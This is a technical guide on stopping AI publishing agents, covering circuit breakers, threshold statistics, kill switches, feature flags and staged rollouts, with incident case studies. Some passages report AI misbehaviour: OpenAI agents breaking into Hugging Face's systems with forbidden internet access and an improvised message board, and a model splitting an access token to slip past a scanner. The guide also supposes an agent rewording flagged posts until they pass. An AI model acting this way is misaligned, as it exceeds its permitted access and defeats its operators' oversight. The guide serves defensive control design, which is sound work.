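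The switch cuts off an agent's access to the model, but an agent that still has a posting credential could publish text it had already written. Unlike deleting a shared provider key, using the switch means other agents can keep working.

MuleSoft argues that operators will act sooner if they can easily undo a halt, because a false alarm then interrupts the agent for only seconds. This is plausible for a publishing account, where a short silence rarely hurts anyone. But MuleSoft also promises that restoring an agent returns it to its exact state before the halt, which for the restaurant agent includes the false claim about the café.

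Axios reports that when one of OpenAI's own agents sets off an alarm, responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. For the example account, that would leave 25 of the 55 minutes to carry out the halt. If the account posted 600 times an hour, responders would run out of time long before the 30-minute deadline.

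## Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts an account automatically when a measured quantity, such as the number of flagged posts, crosses a threshold. Nobody has to notice the problem or decide what to do, so the halt can come within seconds. But a breaker sometimes halts an account when nothing is wrong, and making it react sooner also makes these false trips more common.

AI researchers also use "circuit breaker" for an unrelated training method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text. The breakers in this section work outside the model.

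### The software pattern

Programmers borrowed the circuit breaker from electrical wiring, and Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* made it popular. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on Martin Fowler's website, explains the problem Nygard wanted to prevent. When one program calls another over a network and gets no answer, it waits. If too many calls are waiting at once, they use up the first program's resources and it fails too, which can bring down the programs that depend on it.

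A breaker sits between the two programs and counts failed calls. Its three states take their names from electrical circuits, where current flows only if the circuit is closed. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* describes them as follows:

- Closed: calls go through. If the number of failures within a set period exceeds the threshold, the breaker opens.
- Open: the breaker refuses every call immediately, without trying it. A timer, the time-out, gives the other program a chance to recover.
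- Half-open: when the timer runs out, the breaker lets a few trial requests through. If enough of them succeed in a row, it closes and resets its count. If any of them fails, it opens again and restarts the timer.

The breaker in the sample code of *Circuit Breaker* opens after five failures and tries again after a tenth of a second. The article suggests different thresholds for different errors, such as 10 for timeouts and 3 for failed connections. Microsoft adds that the wait before retrying can grow after each failed attempt, that an error with enough information can open the breaker at once, and that an administrator may need to open or close it by hand.

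### From failed calls to harmful posts

For a publishing account, the breaker goes between the agent and the platform. It should be a separate program that holds the posting credential, so that the agent can post only through the breaker. The breaker lets posts through when it is closed and refuses them when it is open.

A failed call usually produces an error or a time-out, but a platform accepts a harmful post like any other. The breaker therefore needs some other sign of failure. Suppose the operator of the example account uses a classifier, a program that flags posts it judges to be harmful. It catches 80% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. While the account is healthy, the classifier flags 1% of its posts. During the fault, when one post in twenty is harmful, it flags about 5%:

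(0.05 × 0.8) + (0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0495

The sample code would be useless here because it resets its count to zero after every successful call. That works for a server that has stopped answering, since every call fails. But if 5% of posts are flagged, five flags in a row would take almost seven years to appear, on average. A breaker for posts has to count flags over a longer period, without resetting after each unflagged post.

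Trial requests don't transfer well either. If the breaker allowed five trial posts while the fault remained, all five would pass unflagged 78% of the time. To have a 95% chance of at least one flag, it would need 59 trial posts, and a healthy account would publish that many without a flag only 55% of the time. Trial posts would also be public, so it is safer to send them to a private page and have a person read them before the account resumes.

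Microsoft suggests that an open breaker can record the calls it refuses and replay them later. On a publishing account, replaying them would release the whole backlog, including harmful posts, so the operator should discard refused posts or review them before they go out. Microsoft also warns against using one breaker for several independent services, since one service can fail while the others work. However, an account that posts to three sites usually needs a shared breaker, because a false memory or bad instruction affects all three. A trip on one site should halt posting on the others.

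### What a breaker can measure

Classifier flags are only one possible signal. The others fail in different ways.

| Signal | What it can catch | What it misses | What trips it falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting rate | Loops and floods, like Tay's second run | A single false post | Breaking news |
| Classifier flags | Abuse, threats and other harm visible in the wording | Polite errors like the Blue Heron post | Quotations, reports about violence |
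| User reports | Errors that only readers can recognise | Posts that few people see or that readers believe | Organised complaints |
| Blocks by other users | Spam and harassment | False claims that followers enjoy | Unpopular but harmless opinions |
| Repeated text | Loops, one false claim posted many times | The same claim in new words | Weather warnings, standard replies |
| Sudden reach | A post that is going viral | Harm spread over many small posts | A popular, harmless post |

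A circuit breaker can check the posting rate, the classifier's output and repeated text before a post goes out. Reports, blocks and reach are available only after people have seen the post, so a breaker that uses them can shorten an incident but can't prevent the first exposure.

The right threshold also depends on the account. A single complaint from the café's owner would be a good reason to halt the restaurant agent, which posts once a day. Grok's account answers thousands of people a day and probably attracts complaints even when it is working normally, so its breaker would have to trip on an unusual rise in complaints. Some posts justify a halt on their own, so an operator could let one flagged death threat open the breaker but require several flags for rudeness.

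### Choosing the threshold

The simplest rule is to halt at the first flag. If 1% of healthy posts get flagged, a false trip comes every 100 posts on average, or every 100 minutes for the example account. Once the fault appears, the first flag comes after an average of 1/0.0495, or about 20, posts, so the breaker halts the account in about 20 minutes, after about one harmful post. But the operator will soon switch off a breaker that interrupts a healthy account 14 times a day.

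To get fewer false trips, the operator can divide the posts into separate blocks of 50 and halt the account at the end of any block with four or more flags. If each post gets flagged with probability f, independently of the others, the chance of exactly k flags in a block follows the binomial formula:

P(k) = C(50, k) × f^k × (1 − f)^(50 − k)

Here C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k posts out of 50. The chance of four or more flags is one minus the chances of zero, one, two and three:

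Healthy (f = 0.01): 1 − (0.6050 + 0.3056 + 0.0756 + 0.0122) = 0.0016

Faulty (f = 0.0495): 1 − (0.0790 + 0.2057 + 0.2625 + 0.2187) = 0.234

About one healthy block in 630 therefore causes a false trip, or one every three weeks. During the fault, reaching four flags takes 4.3 blocks on average, or about three and a half hours. In that time the account publishes about 11 harmful posts, which get 53,000 views. The operator's budget was 20,000 views, or four harmful posts, and the fault produces four in 80 minutes.

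### Keeping a running sum

Fixed blocks can miss a cluster of flags that spans two blocks. If three flags come at the end of one block and three more at the start of the next, the account has had six flags in quick succession, but neither block reaches four.

A running-sum test called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", avoids this problem. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for monitoring industrial production. In a version for the example account, each flagged post adds 39 points to a total and each unflagged post subtracts one. The total can't go below zero, and the breaker halts the account when the total reaches a set threshold.

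The points reflect how strongly each post suggests a fault. A flag is 4.95 times as likely during the fault as on a healthy account (0.0495/0.01), and an unflagged post is 0.96 times as likely (0.9505/0.99). Multiplying these ratios combines the evidence from many posts, and adding their logarithms, about 1.60 and −0.041, is equivalent. Dividing both logarithms by 0.041 gives steps of roughly +39 and −1. The floor at zero prevents the score from falling so far during a long healthy period that it would hide a later fault.

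Suppose the threshold is 85. The first flag brings the total to 39, and ten unflagged posts reduce it to 29. A second flag raises it to 68, and five more unflagged posts bring it down to 63. A third flag takes it to 102, and the breaker halts the account.

The table compares the rules for the example account, assuming that the fault starts at the beginning of a block or with the running sum at zero.

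| Rule | Average time to catch the fault | Average views by then | Average time between false trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flag | 20 minutes | 5,000 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Two flags in a block of 50 | 70 minutes | 17,500 | 9 hours |
| Four flags in a block of 50 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 53,000 | 22 days |
| Running sum reaches 85 | 78 minutes | 19,500 | 37 hours |
| Running sum reaches 150 | 2 hours 23 minutes | 36,000 | 23 days |

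With a threshold of 150, the running sum has about as few false trips as the four-flag rule and catches the fault more than an hour sooner, but that is still too slow for the budget. A threshold of 85 and the two-flag rule are both fast enough, and the threshold of 85 causes only a quarter as many false trips. If the owner needs ten minutes to check the account and restart it, a false trip every 37 hours takes away less than half a percent of its posting time, though the account loses much more time if the trip comes just after the owner has gone to bed.

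The running sum also works well against a sudden, severe fault. If every post becomes harmful, the total passes 85 at the third flag, after an average of 3.75 posts. A breaker that applies the four-flag rule only at the end of each block could let all 50 posts through.

These averages don't apply to a fault that the classifier always misses. False flags also tend to cluster. A harmless account that spends an afternoon quoting war reports may collect several in an hour, so false trips will probably be more frequent than the table suggests. An operator can check this by running the rule on the account's past posts before relying on it.

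### What stock markets show

Financial exchanges have used automatic halts for decades. Under the current US rules, which Investor.gov summarises in *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. The first two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m.

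The exchanges took several attempts to arrive at these thresholds. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by US exchanges with advisers from trading firms, traces their history. The first rules, from 1988, set the thresholds at falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index (then 12% and 19%). As the index rose, those points came to represent a smaller percentage fall. The exchanges raised the lower threshold to 350 points in 1997, but that October it triggered a halt when the index was down only 4.54%. Staff at the US markets regulator later concluded that the threshold had been much too low. The exchanges moved to 10% in 1998, which was too high to trigger a halt in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes.

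A fixed count can go wrong in the same way on a growing account. Suppose the example account's breaker trips at four flags in 50 minutes, and the account then speeds up to 600 posts an hour. Even while healthy, it would average five flags in that time, so the breaker would trip in most 50-minute periods.

The US halts for single shares instead use a moving baseline, the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the permitted band around that average and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. A breaker for an AI account could similarly compare the account's posting rate with its own recent rate. But because the baseline moves, an account that sped up slowly enough would never trip the breaker.

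In the flash crash, a much shorter pause seems to have helped. A safeguard at CME, a futures exchange, paused trading in its main S&P 500 contract for five seconds. Duffy (2010) of CME told the Senate that the contract then gained more than 40 points in three minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure eased and buyers returned after the pause. But the automated selling program that had contributed to the crash kept running for about six more minutes. The pause also covered only futures, while some individual shares fell as low as one cent. An advisory committee judged that the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

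The market-wide breaker tripped four times in March 2020, including on 16 March, one second after the market opened. The Working Group found that the halts reached all of the more than 9,000 listed securities in time. At CME, however, staff had to halt trading by hand after hearing the announcement on a conference call. This took about a minute, during which traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts. A single manual step can also delay a halt to an AI account, even if detection is automatic. If the account publishes 600 posts an hour, a one-minute delay allows ten more posts.

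It is less clear that the market needed those halts. The Working Group concluded that they appeared to calm trading without causing harm, but it could not observe the same days without them. Vereckey interviewed the finance professor Hui Chen for *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Chen saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working before the halts and thinks it would probably have been fine without them. Chen recommends looking for direct evidence of disorder instead of relying on price alone.

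### Rushing before a halt

China had a much worse experience. On 1 January 2016 it introduced a breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move in the main index and for the rest of the day after a 7% move. On 4 January the market hit the first threshold at 1:12 p.m. and the second within seven minutes of reopening. On 7 January it hit the first at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58, about a minute after reopening. The authorities suspended the breaker the next day, after four trading days.

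One explanation is the "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it comes and so trigger it. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* (Jian, Zhu and colleagues) found that sudden price jumps became more likely as the Chinese index neared a threshold, and found no such pattern in a comparison period without the breaker. However, general volatility didn't rise near the threshold, and the breaker was in force for only four days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Kim, Suardi and Zhao) also found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to its volatility.

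The American evidence is mixed. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that predicts a magnet effect, and finds that volatility and trading rose as US markets approached the threshold. But WFE, the exchanges' international trade association, found that traders tended to hold back just before the March 2020 halts, and the Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. Both bodies represent exchanges, which have a stake in the rules they assessed, but their findings are at least a reason to doubt that every breaker causes a rush.

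An AI agent has no shares to sell, so this motive doesn't apply, but it might still adapt to a limit it can see. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that ran into a scanner for access tokens. The model split a token into two disguised pieces so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it, then reassembled it later. An agent told to publish ten posts by noon might similarly reword its flagged posts until they passed. The operator should therefore keep the breaker's running total and threshold where the agent can't read or change them.

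A pause is also less likely to fix an account than to fix a market. In a falling market, the immediate problem may be a shortage of buyers, and a few minutes can give them time to return. An account's false memory will still be there when the pause ends, however long it lasts. A short pause can work if the problem comes from outside the account, as in Tay's loop with other accounts, which could continue only while Tay kept replying.

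European rules also require trading firms to have a manual backup. Under *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. The EU's markets regulator calls this "kill functionality" essential, particularly when an algorithm isn't behaving as expected (ESMA, 2017). The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order. The equivalent for a publishing account would be a control that cancels every queued post on every platform, along with a record of which agent wrote each one. Completed trades can sometimes be reversed, as when options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that came in after the March 2020 halts, but deleting a post doesn't make people forget what they read.

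### Pausing unless a person intervenes

A breaker can alert a person and then halt the account unless that person finds in time that the alarm is false, which is a middle course between halting at once and waiting for a decision. OpenAI adopted a similar rule for its own agents after they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during cybersecurity tests in July 2026.

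The case shows why a default matters, because some people in the company had seen warning signs for weeks but nobody was required to stop anything in response. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access, in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board, and the tests later resumed.

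OpenAI's rule includes two 30-minute periods, set out in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. The most serious alerts page its safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reports both periods. Other accounts differ on what the 30 minutes refers to. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* describes it as the target for raising an alert, and Axios describes it as the time responders have to identify a false alarm.

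Together, the two periods allow an hour between detection and the pause, which is longer than the 55 minutes available for the example account. The delay could be longer still, because the first period is only a target. The rule also relies on people to carry out the pause. OpenAI describes fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues as its eventual goal, so for now the pause may not happen if nobody answers the alert.

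A timer can halt a publishing account without anyone's help. Suppose the breaker alerts the owner when the running sum reaches 60 points, instead of halting the account at 85. During a fault, the sum reaches 60 after an average of 51 minutes, by which time the account has published about 2.5 harmful posts. The remaining budget gives the owner another 29 minutes to clear the alarm before the breaker halts the account automatically. False alarms become more frequent, at one every 10 or 11 hours, but they interrupt posting only if the owner doesn't respond. For a fault that makes every post harmful, 29 minutes would be far too long, so the breaker should still halt the account at once if the total jumps to a higher threshold.

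OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company had used its knowledge of the incident to improve its detection of the same kinds of behaviour, and the next fault may look different.

OpenAI has also had to deal with false trips. In an earlier system for a long-running internal model, the monitor could pause a session, and the user could let it continue after a false alarm. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and later adjusted it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. In OpenAI's service for outside developers, the monitor can also stop a conversation over legitimate activity, but there is no general way to resume it, according to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*. The monitor works alongside the agent instead of approving each action first, so a harmful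 action may be complete before the monitor stops the conversation. An alert that marks a request as paused confirms only that OpenAI registered the block, so the operator still has to check whether the agent has stopped.

### Deliberate false trips

If enough complaints can silence an account, people who dislike it have a reason to complain. With a threshold of ten reports an hour, for example, ten people could keep an account offline by reporting harmless posts every time it returned. Attackers could also try to trigger the classifier by asking an account that answers questions to explain or quote a slur, because the classifier might flag a reasonable answer. With the running sum at 85, three such flags within 35 posts are always enough to halt the example account.

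Limiting how much any one person can contribute is usually a better defence than raising the threshold, which also lets a real fault run longer. The breaker could count only one flag per user in a given period, so that a halt would require three different users. Someone with many accounts could still get around this, though it would take more effort. Flags could also count for more when they come from people who usually disagree, as with Community Notes on X.

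If all the flags come from one conversation, the breaker can halt just that conversation. Reports from strangers can start the owner's 29-minute timer instead of causing an immediate halt. An attacker would then succeed only if the owner didn't respond, but a group sending false alarms all night could still wear the owner down.

Repeated false trips can also make a more serious attack easier. An operator who has dealt with five in a morning may turn the breaker off, and the attackers can then try to provoke harmful posts. To make this harder, the operator can require a second person's approval to disable the breaker and set it to turn back on after an hour.

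## Feature flags and manual kill switches

A circuit breaker would probably have missed the Blue Heron post, so stopping that kind of mistake takes a person with a control that works in seconds and needs no new code. Programmers usually build such controls from feature flags, which are settings that turn a function on or off while the software is running. A kill switch is a control of this kind prepared in advance for emergencies.

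*Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, an article on Martin Fowler's website, sorts flags partly by how long they last. Programmers should usually remove a flag that hides an unfinished feature within a week or two, but operators may keep a few kill switches almost indefinitely. One online retailer, for example, could turn off many non-critical features of its purchasing pages just before a popular product went on sale. The article compares these switches to manually operated circuit breakers.

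### How a change reaches the software

How quickly an operator can change a flag depends on where it is stored. If the value is in the code, changing it means releasing a new version. If the program reads it only at start-up, somebody has to restart the program. A configuration file avoids both problems on a single machine, and an outside service can send one change to many machines.

A file on the agent's own computer is a poor place for a kill switch. An agent that can edit its own instructions could also edit a flag stored beside them, and an owner who is away from the computer may be unable to reach the file.

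LaunchDarkly, which sells a flag service, describes the usual arrangement. When a program starts, it downloads the current flag values and keeps them in memory, so checking a flag takes almost no time. The service then pushes each change to the program over a connection that stays open. A program that can't keep a connection open can poll instead, requesting the current values at regular intervals. Polling once a minute delays a halt by 30 seconds on average. The example account has 55 minutes to spare, but an account posting at Tay's average rate has only 33 seconds, so it would need pushed updates.

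The program that holds the posting credential should check the flag immediately before it sends each post. If the agent checks only when it starts writing, a post in progress when the flag changes will still go out. The owner still has to revoke a stolen credential, because a thief can use it to post without checking the flag.

### When the software can't read the flag

A program that loses contact with the flag service can keep posting (fail open), stop posting (fail closed) or keep using the last flag value it received (fail stale). "Fail open" is easy to misread because an open circuit breaker blocks posts.

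According to LaunchDarkly's support pages, a program that is already running its software keeps its last known flag values by default during an outage, while a newly started one uses fallback values that its programmers wrote into the code. This works well for most software, but it can defeat a kill switch. If the last value was "on" and the operator turns posting off during the outage, the account keeps posting.

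The problem can also continue after the outage ends. LaunchDarkly's *Web application unavailable and flag delivery evaluations have elevated failure rate* warns that some programs had logged that they were "giving up permanently" on the connection, and that customers might have to restart them. An operator could then see the flag set to "off" in the control panel while the account was still posting.

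Sometimes the operator can't change the flag. In October 2025 a failure at Amazon's cloud service disrupted LaunchDarkly for about a day. LaunchDarkly's *What happened, what we learned, and how we're improving* reports that in the first phase, which lasted almost 12 hours, affected customers couldn't log in to manage their flags. An internal change then caused customers' programs to retry their connections so often that they overwhelmed the service that pushes updates. At the peak, about 99% of connections from server software failed worldwide, and the service in the United States didn't recover until after midnight.

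FireHydrant, which sells tools for managing incidents, was one of the customers affected. Its *Service Status Update* (2025) explains that its flags fell back to "false" when LaunchDarkly became unreachable. Some access rules then denied everyone, and FireHydrant's customers couldn't manually page their staff through its website or Slack for 1 hour and 14 minutes. Engineers restored service by writing the correct values into the code.

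A flag's name matters because "false" is a common fallback value. If the value falls back to false, a flag called "posting allowed" stops the account, while one called "halt posting" lets it continue.

There is a reasonable case for failing open. Suppose the flag service is unreachable for 24 hours a year and the account develops ten faults a year. If the two are unrelated, a fault will begin during an outage only about once in 36 years. Failing closed would block 1,440 of the example account's posts every year to prevent that one incident, which the owner could still stop by revoking the credential.

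A fault in the account and an outage of the flag service may well be related. A bad change can break both the account and its controls, and an attacker who has taken over the agent may be able to block its connection to the flag service. Pausing unnecessarily also usually does less harm than publishing a bad post, because the account can publish most delayed posts later but can't undo a harmful one. Most publishing accounts should therefore fail closed, meaning they stop posting when they can't reach the flag service. An account that publishes flood warnings is a plausible exception, because its silence could hurt someone.

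An account that fails closed can still keep posting through a short outage. The operator can make permission to post expire after, say, 15 minutes unless the software renews it. For example, a separate program can write the current time into a flag every minute, with posts blocked when that time is more than 15 minutes old. The example account would then keep running during a short failure like the one in LaunchDarkly's *Flag delivery errors in Streaming API* (2026), which disrupted new connections for 12 minutes. If the operator turned posting off during a longer failure, the account would stop within 15 minutes, well under its 55-minute limit. At 600 posts an hour the limit is 5.5 minutes, so permission would have to expire sooner and short outages would interrupt posting more often.

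### Flags for the example account

In *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues at Google recommend building reduced modes of service instead of treating a system as either fully up or fully down. For a publishing account, that means separate flags for different kinds of post, as well as one for everything.

| Flag turned off | What it stops | What it preserves | Main weakness |
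|---|---|---|---|
| All posting | Every new post | Drafts and private logs | Loses every harmless post |
| Replies | Abuse provoked by other users, loops with other bots | The account's own posts | A false memory can still appear in those posts |
| Images | Abusive or faked pictures | Text posts | Some text makes no sense without its picture |
| Links | Scams and malicious pages | Posts without links | Readers lose links to sources |
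| One topic, such as medicines | Repeats of a wrong drug dose | Football scores and other topics | The software may not recognise the topic |
| One language | Errors that the operator's staff can't read | Posts in other languages | Mixed-language posts |

Turning off replies would have ended Tay's loop with other accounts while still letting it post on its own. xAI similarly restricted Grok's images while the account kept answering in text.

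The first four flags are easy to enforce because software can tell from a post's structure whether it is a reply or contains an image or link. Flags for topics and languages need a classifier or a word list. A filter that blocks the name "Blue Heron" would miss a post that calls it "the café by the station". For these two flags, the software should hold any post it is unsure about. If a post contains a blocked image, the software should hold the whole post, because removing only the image may change what the text means.

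A narrow flag can give the operator much more time to investigate. Suppose nine in ten of the example account's harmful posts contain images, and the operator turns images off ten minutes after the first catch. On average, the account publishes half a harmful post in those ten minutes. It then publishes 0.3 harmful posts an hour instead of three, so the remaining budget of 2.25 harmful posts lasts seven and a half hours.

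If the operator has guessed wrong and the fault has nothing to do with images, only 45 minutes remain. When the cause is unclear, it is still safer to halt everything first and then use the flags to restore one kind of post at a time.

More flags also mean more to test. Even with one topic and one language, the six flags allow 33 different behaviours, because the other five can be combined in 32 ways while posting is on, and nothing goes out while it is off. A small set of flags that the operator has tested is probably more useful in an emergency than dozens of untested ones.

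### A reused flag at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost over $460 million in 2012 after reusing an old flag. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the fault back nine years.

Knight had stopped using a trading function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares traded so that it would stop once it had filled the order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in the software and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop after filling an order.

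In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a different purpose and reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check.

The first signs came on 1 August at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began sending emails that mentioned Power Peg. It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

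After the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending new orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. The eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million per minute of trading.

Knight made things worse when it tried to roll back. Its staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which still contained the old Power Peg code. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so they activated Power Peg on those servers too.

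Reusing an old feature flag could make a publishing account skip its safety checks after a rollback. Suppose an operator once had a "breaking news" flag that let urgent posts skip the classifier, and later reuses it to turn on a new layout. The layout causes trouble, so the operator restores the old version of the software but leaves the flag on. In that version the flag still turns off the classifier check, so every news post now skips it. To prevent this, the operator should delete old code together with its flag, never give an old flag a new meaning, and save the flag settings with each version of the software.

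Removing stale flags would not have solved Knight's other problem, which was that its staff kept looking for the cause while the system kept trading. The SEC concluded that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

### Google's red button

Google had a better control in place when its cloud service failed on 12 June 2025, but using it still took 40 minutes. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints Google's incident report. The failure began in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud is permitted.

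Google added a new check to its Service Control program on 29 May and installed it region by region. The check ran only when a certain kind of policy existed, and none existed during the installation, so the gradual release never tested it. On 12 June somebody added such a policy with some fields left blank. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed everywhere.

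The new check came with a "red button", a switch that could disable it. Measured from the start of the incident, the response went as follows:

- 2 minutes: engineers were investigating.
- 10 minutes: they had found the cause and were preparing the red button.
- 25 minutes: the button was ready.
- 40 minutes: they had finished applying it in every region, and smaller regions were starting to recover.
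- About 1 hour: Google published its first notice. The outage had also taken down the page it uses for such notices.
- Up to 2 hours 40 minutes: the large region us-central1 recovered.

Thirty of the 40 minutes passed after the engineers had found the cause. The same delay would just fit the example account's budget, since two more harmful posts would go out after the first was caught. If the account posted 600 times an hour, 20 more harmful posts would go out. An operator of a fast account therefore needs a switch that is ready before anything goes wrong.

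Turning off the faulty check also didn't restore the service immediately. According to Google's preliminary times, reported in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), every region except us-central1 recovered almost two hours after the outage began. In us-central1, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded their shared database. The usual remedy is to make each copy wait a random time before retrying, and longer after each failure, but Google hadn't built this in. A company that runs thousands of agents could have the same problem if they all reconnect to its flag service at once, and agents that fail closed would publish nothing until they reconnected.

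Google's report says the new check should also have had a feature flag, which would have let staff turn it on gradually, starting with internal projects. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) finds it puzzling that the check had a red button but no flag, because engineers usually build red buttons out of flags. Google promised to put future changes to critical programs behind flags that are off by default.

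It also promised to make Service Control fail open, so that a broken check wouldn't block customers' requests. That suits a cloud service, because its customers' own services stop when it does. It would be a bad rule for an account's safety checks, because a crashed classifier would then let every post through.

### Cloudflare's kill switch

On 5 December 2025, a kill switch caused an outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites. Its engineers were rolling out protection against a newly discovered security flaw when they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the change (Cloudflare, 2025). They didn't need the tool, so they turned it off.

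The engineers followed the standard procedure and used a kill switch that had worked several times before. But they had never applied it to a rule whose action was "execute", which runs another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, then crashed when it looked for the results the rule would have produced. The bug had gone unnoticed for years.

The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network within a minute. Automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50, but engineers didn't reverse the change until 09:11. Service returned a minute later. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

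Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still favours kill switches because they let operators respond to problems nobody predicted, but argues that every reliability feature adds complexity and so creates new ways to fail. A publishing account's link flag could have a similar bug, where the software blocks the link correctly and then crashes while trying to make a preview of it. The operator would find this only by testing the flag on posts with links, including replies and posts with images.

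Cloudflare had also had trouble reaching a kill switch in July 2019, when a faulty rule in its web firewall caused an outage. The Register (2019) reports that the company used a "global kill" to disable the rules at 14:09 UTC, nearly half an hour after the trouble began. Finding the cause took about 20 minutes. According to Cloudflare's account, quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks* (2019), staff then couldn't log in to the control panel because the login system ran on Cloudflare's own failed network. Some had also lost access because a security feature disabled credentials they rarely used.

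Six years later, similar problems slowed the response again. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) says that in the December outage and a longer one on 18 November, security systems kept staff from the tools they needed, and some internal tools were down because they depended on the parts that had failed. A private owner can make the same mistake by running the agent, the alerts and the kill switch on one home computer.

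Cloudflare announced on 1 May 2026, a month after its target date, that it had finished its repair programme, "Code Orange: Fail Small". Cloudflare (2026) describes a new system, Snapstone, that releases configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically if they cause problems. It can handle control flags like the one involved in December. Where possible, software that receives unreadable settings now keeps using the last good ones. If there are none, it fails open or closed, depending on which does less damage. Cloudflare also built backup ways to log in to 18 key services.

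The results are encouraging, but it is too early to judge them. Cloudflare had another outage on 20 February 2026, while the work was under way. As of October, its list of outage posts showed no later outage that it had caused itself. Such failures were already rare, so a few months without one is weak evidence of improvement.

Gradual release limits how far a bad change can spread, but it also slows down an emergency stop. The operator of a publishing account can avoid this delay by applying changes that can only reduce what the account publishes, such as turning off replies, everywhere at once. A change that could let more through should still spread gradually, even if it turns something off, as disabling a classifier does.

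### Practising the stop

Walcer and colleagues recommend testing before an emergency both that a control works and that staff know how to use it. They describe a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016 in which a risky method of reducing load set off further failures. They also recommend having backup ways to communicate. When a failure in 2017 logged millions of users out of their Google accounts, Google's teams had expected to coordinate the response through Google's own chat and video services.

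More than 200 Cloudflare staff practised the company's emergency procedures in an exercise on 7 April 2026. A drill for a single account can be much smaller. Once a month, at a quiet hour, somebody on the rota logs in from scratch on a phone, turns off all posting and watches the public page. The drill can measure only part of the response delay, from the decision to stop posting to the last post. A different person should do it each time, which also keeps rarely used credentials active.

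Suppose something breaks the switch about once a year, at a random time, and each drill finds and repairs the damage. The switch would be broken about 37% of the time with yearly drills and about 4% of the time with monthly drills. If each monthly drill stopped the example account for five minutes, the account would publish 60 fewer posts a year.

Some drills should also cut the connection to the flag service, to check that posting stops when permission expires. Others should test the narrower flags on each kind of post, preferably on a private copy of the account. After turning posting back on, the operator should watch the public page for several more minutes in case a backlog of refused posts appears.

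## Staged rollouts

Operators can also use flags for a staged rollout, in which each change first applies to only a small part of the account's activity. This can limit the harm from a fault that nobody has found yet. A staged rollout can cover anything that changes what the account writes, such as a new model or an edit to its instructions.

### The procedure

Suppose an account writes 100,000 public replies a day, and its operator wants to switch to a new model. The operator sends 1% of requests, called the canary group, to the new model and the rest, called the control group, to the old one. After a set waiting period, the operator compares the two groups. If the canary group has done about as well as the control group, the operator widens the release to perhaps 10% and waits again. If it has done clearly worse, the operator sends every request back to the old model.

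Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers, explains why both groups should run at the same time. An operator who switches everything on Monday and compares the results with Sunday's can't tell the effect of the new model from the effect of the weekend. The operator should also count each group's errors separately. In Google's example, a canary group with 5% of the traffic fails 20% of its requests. That raises the overall error rate by only one percentage point, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation.

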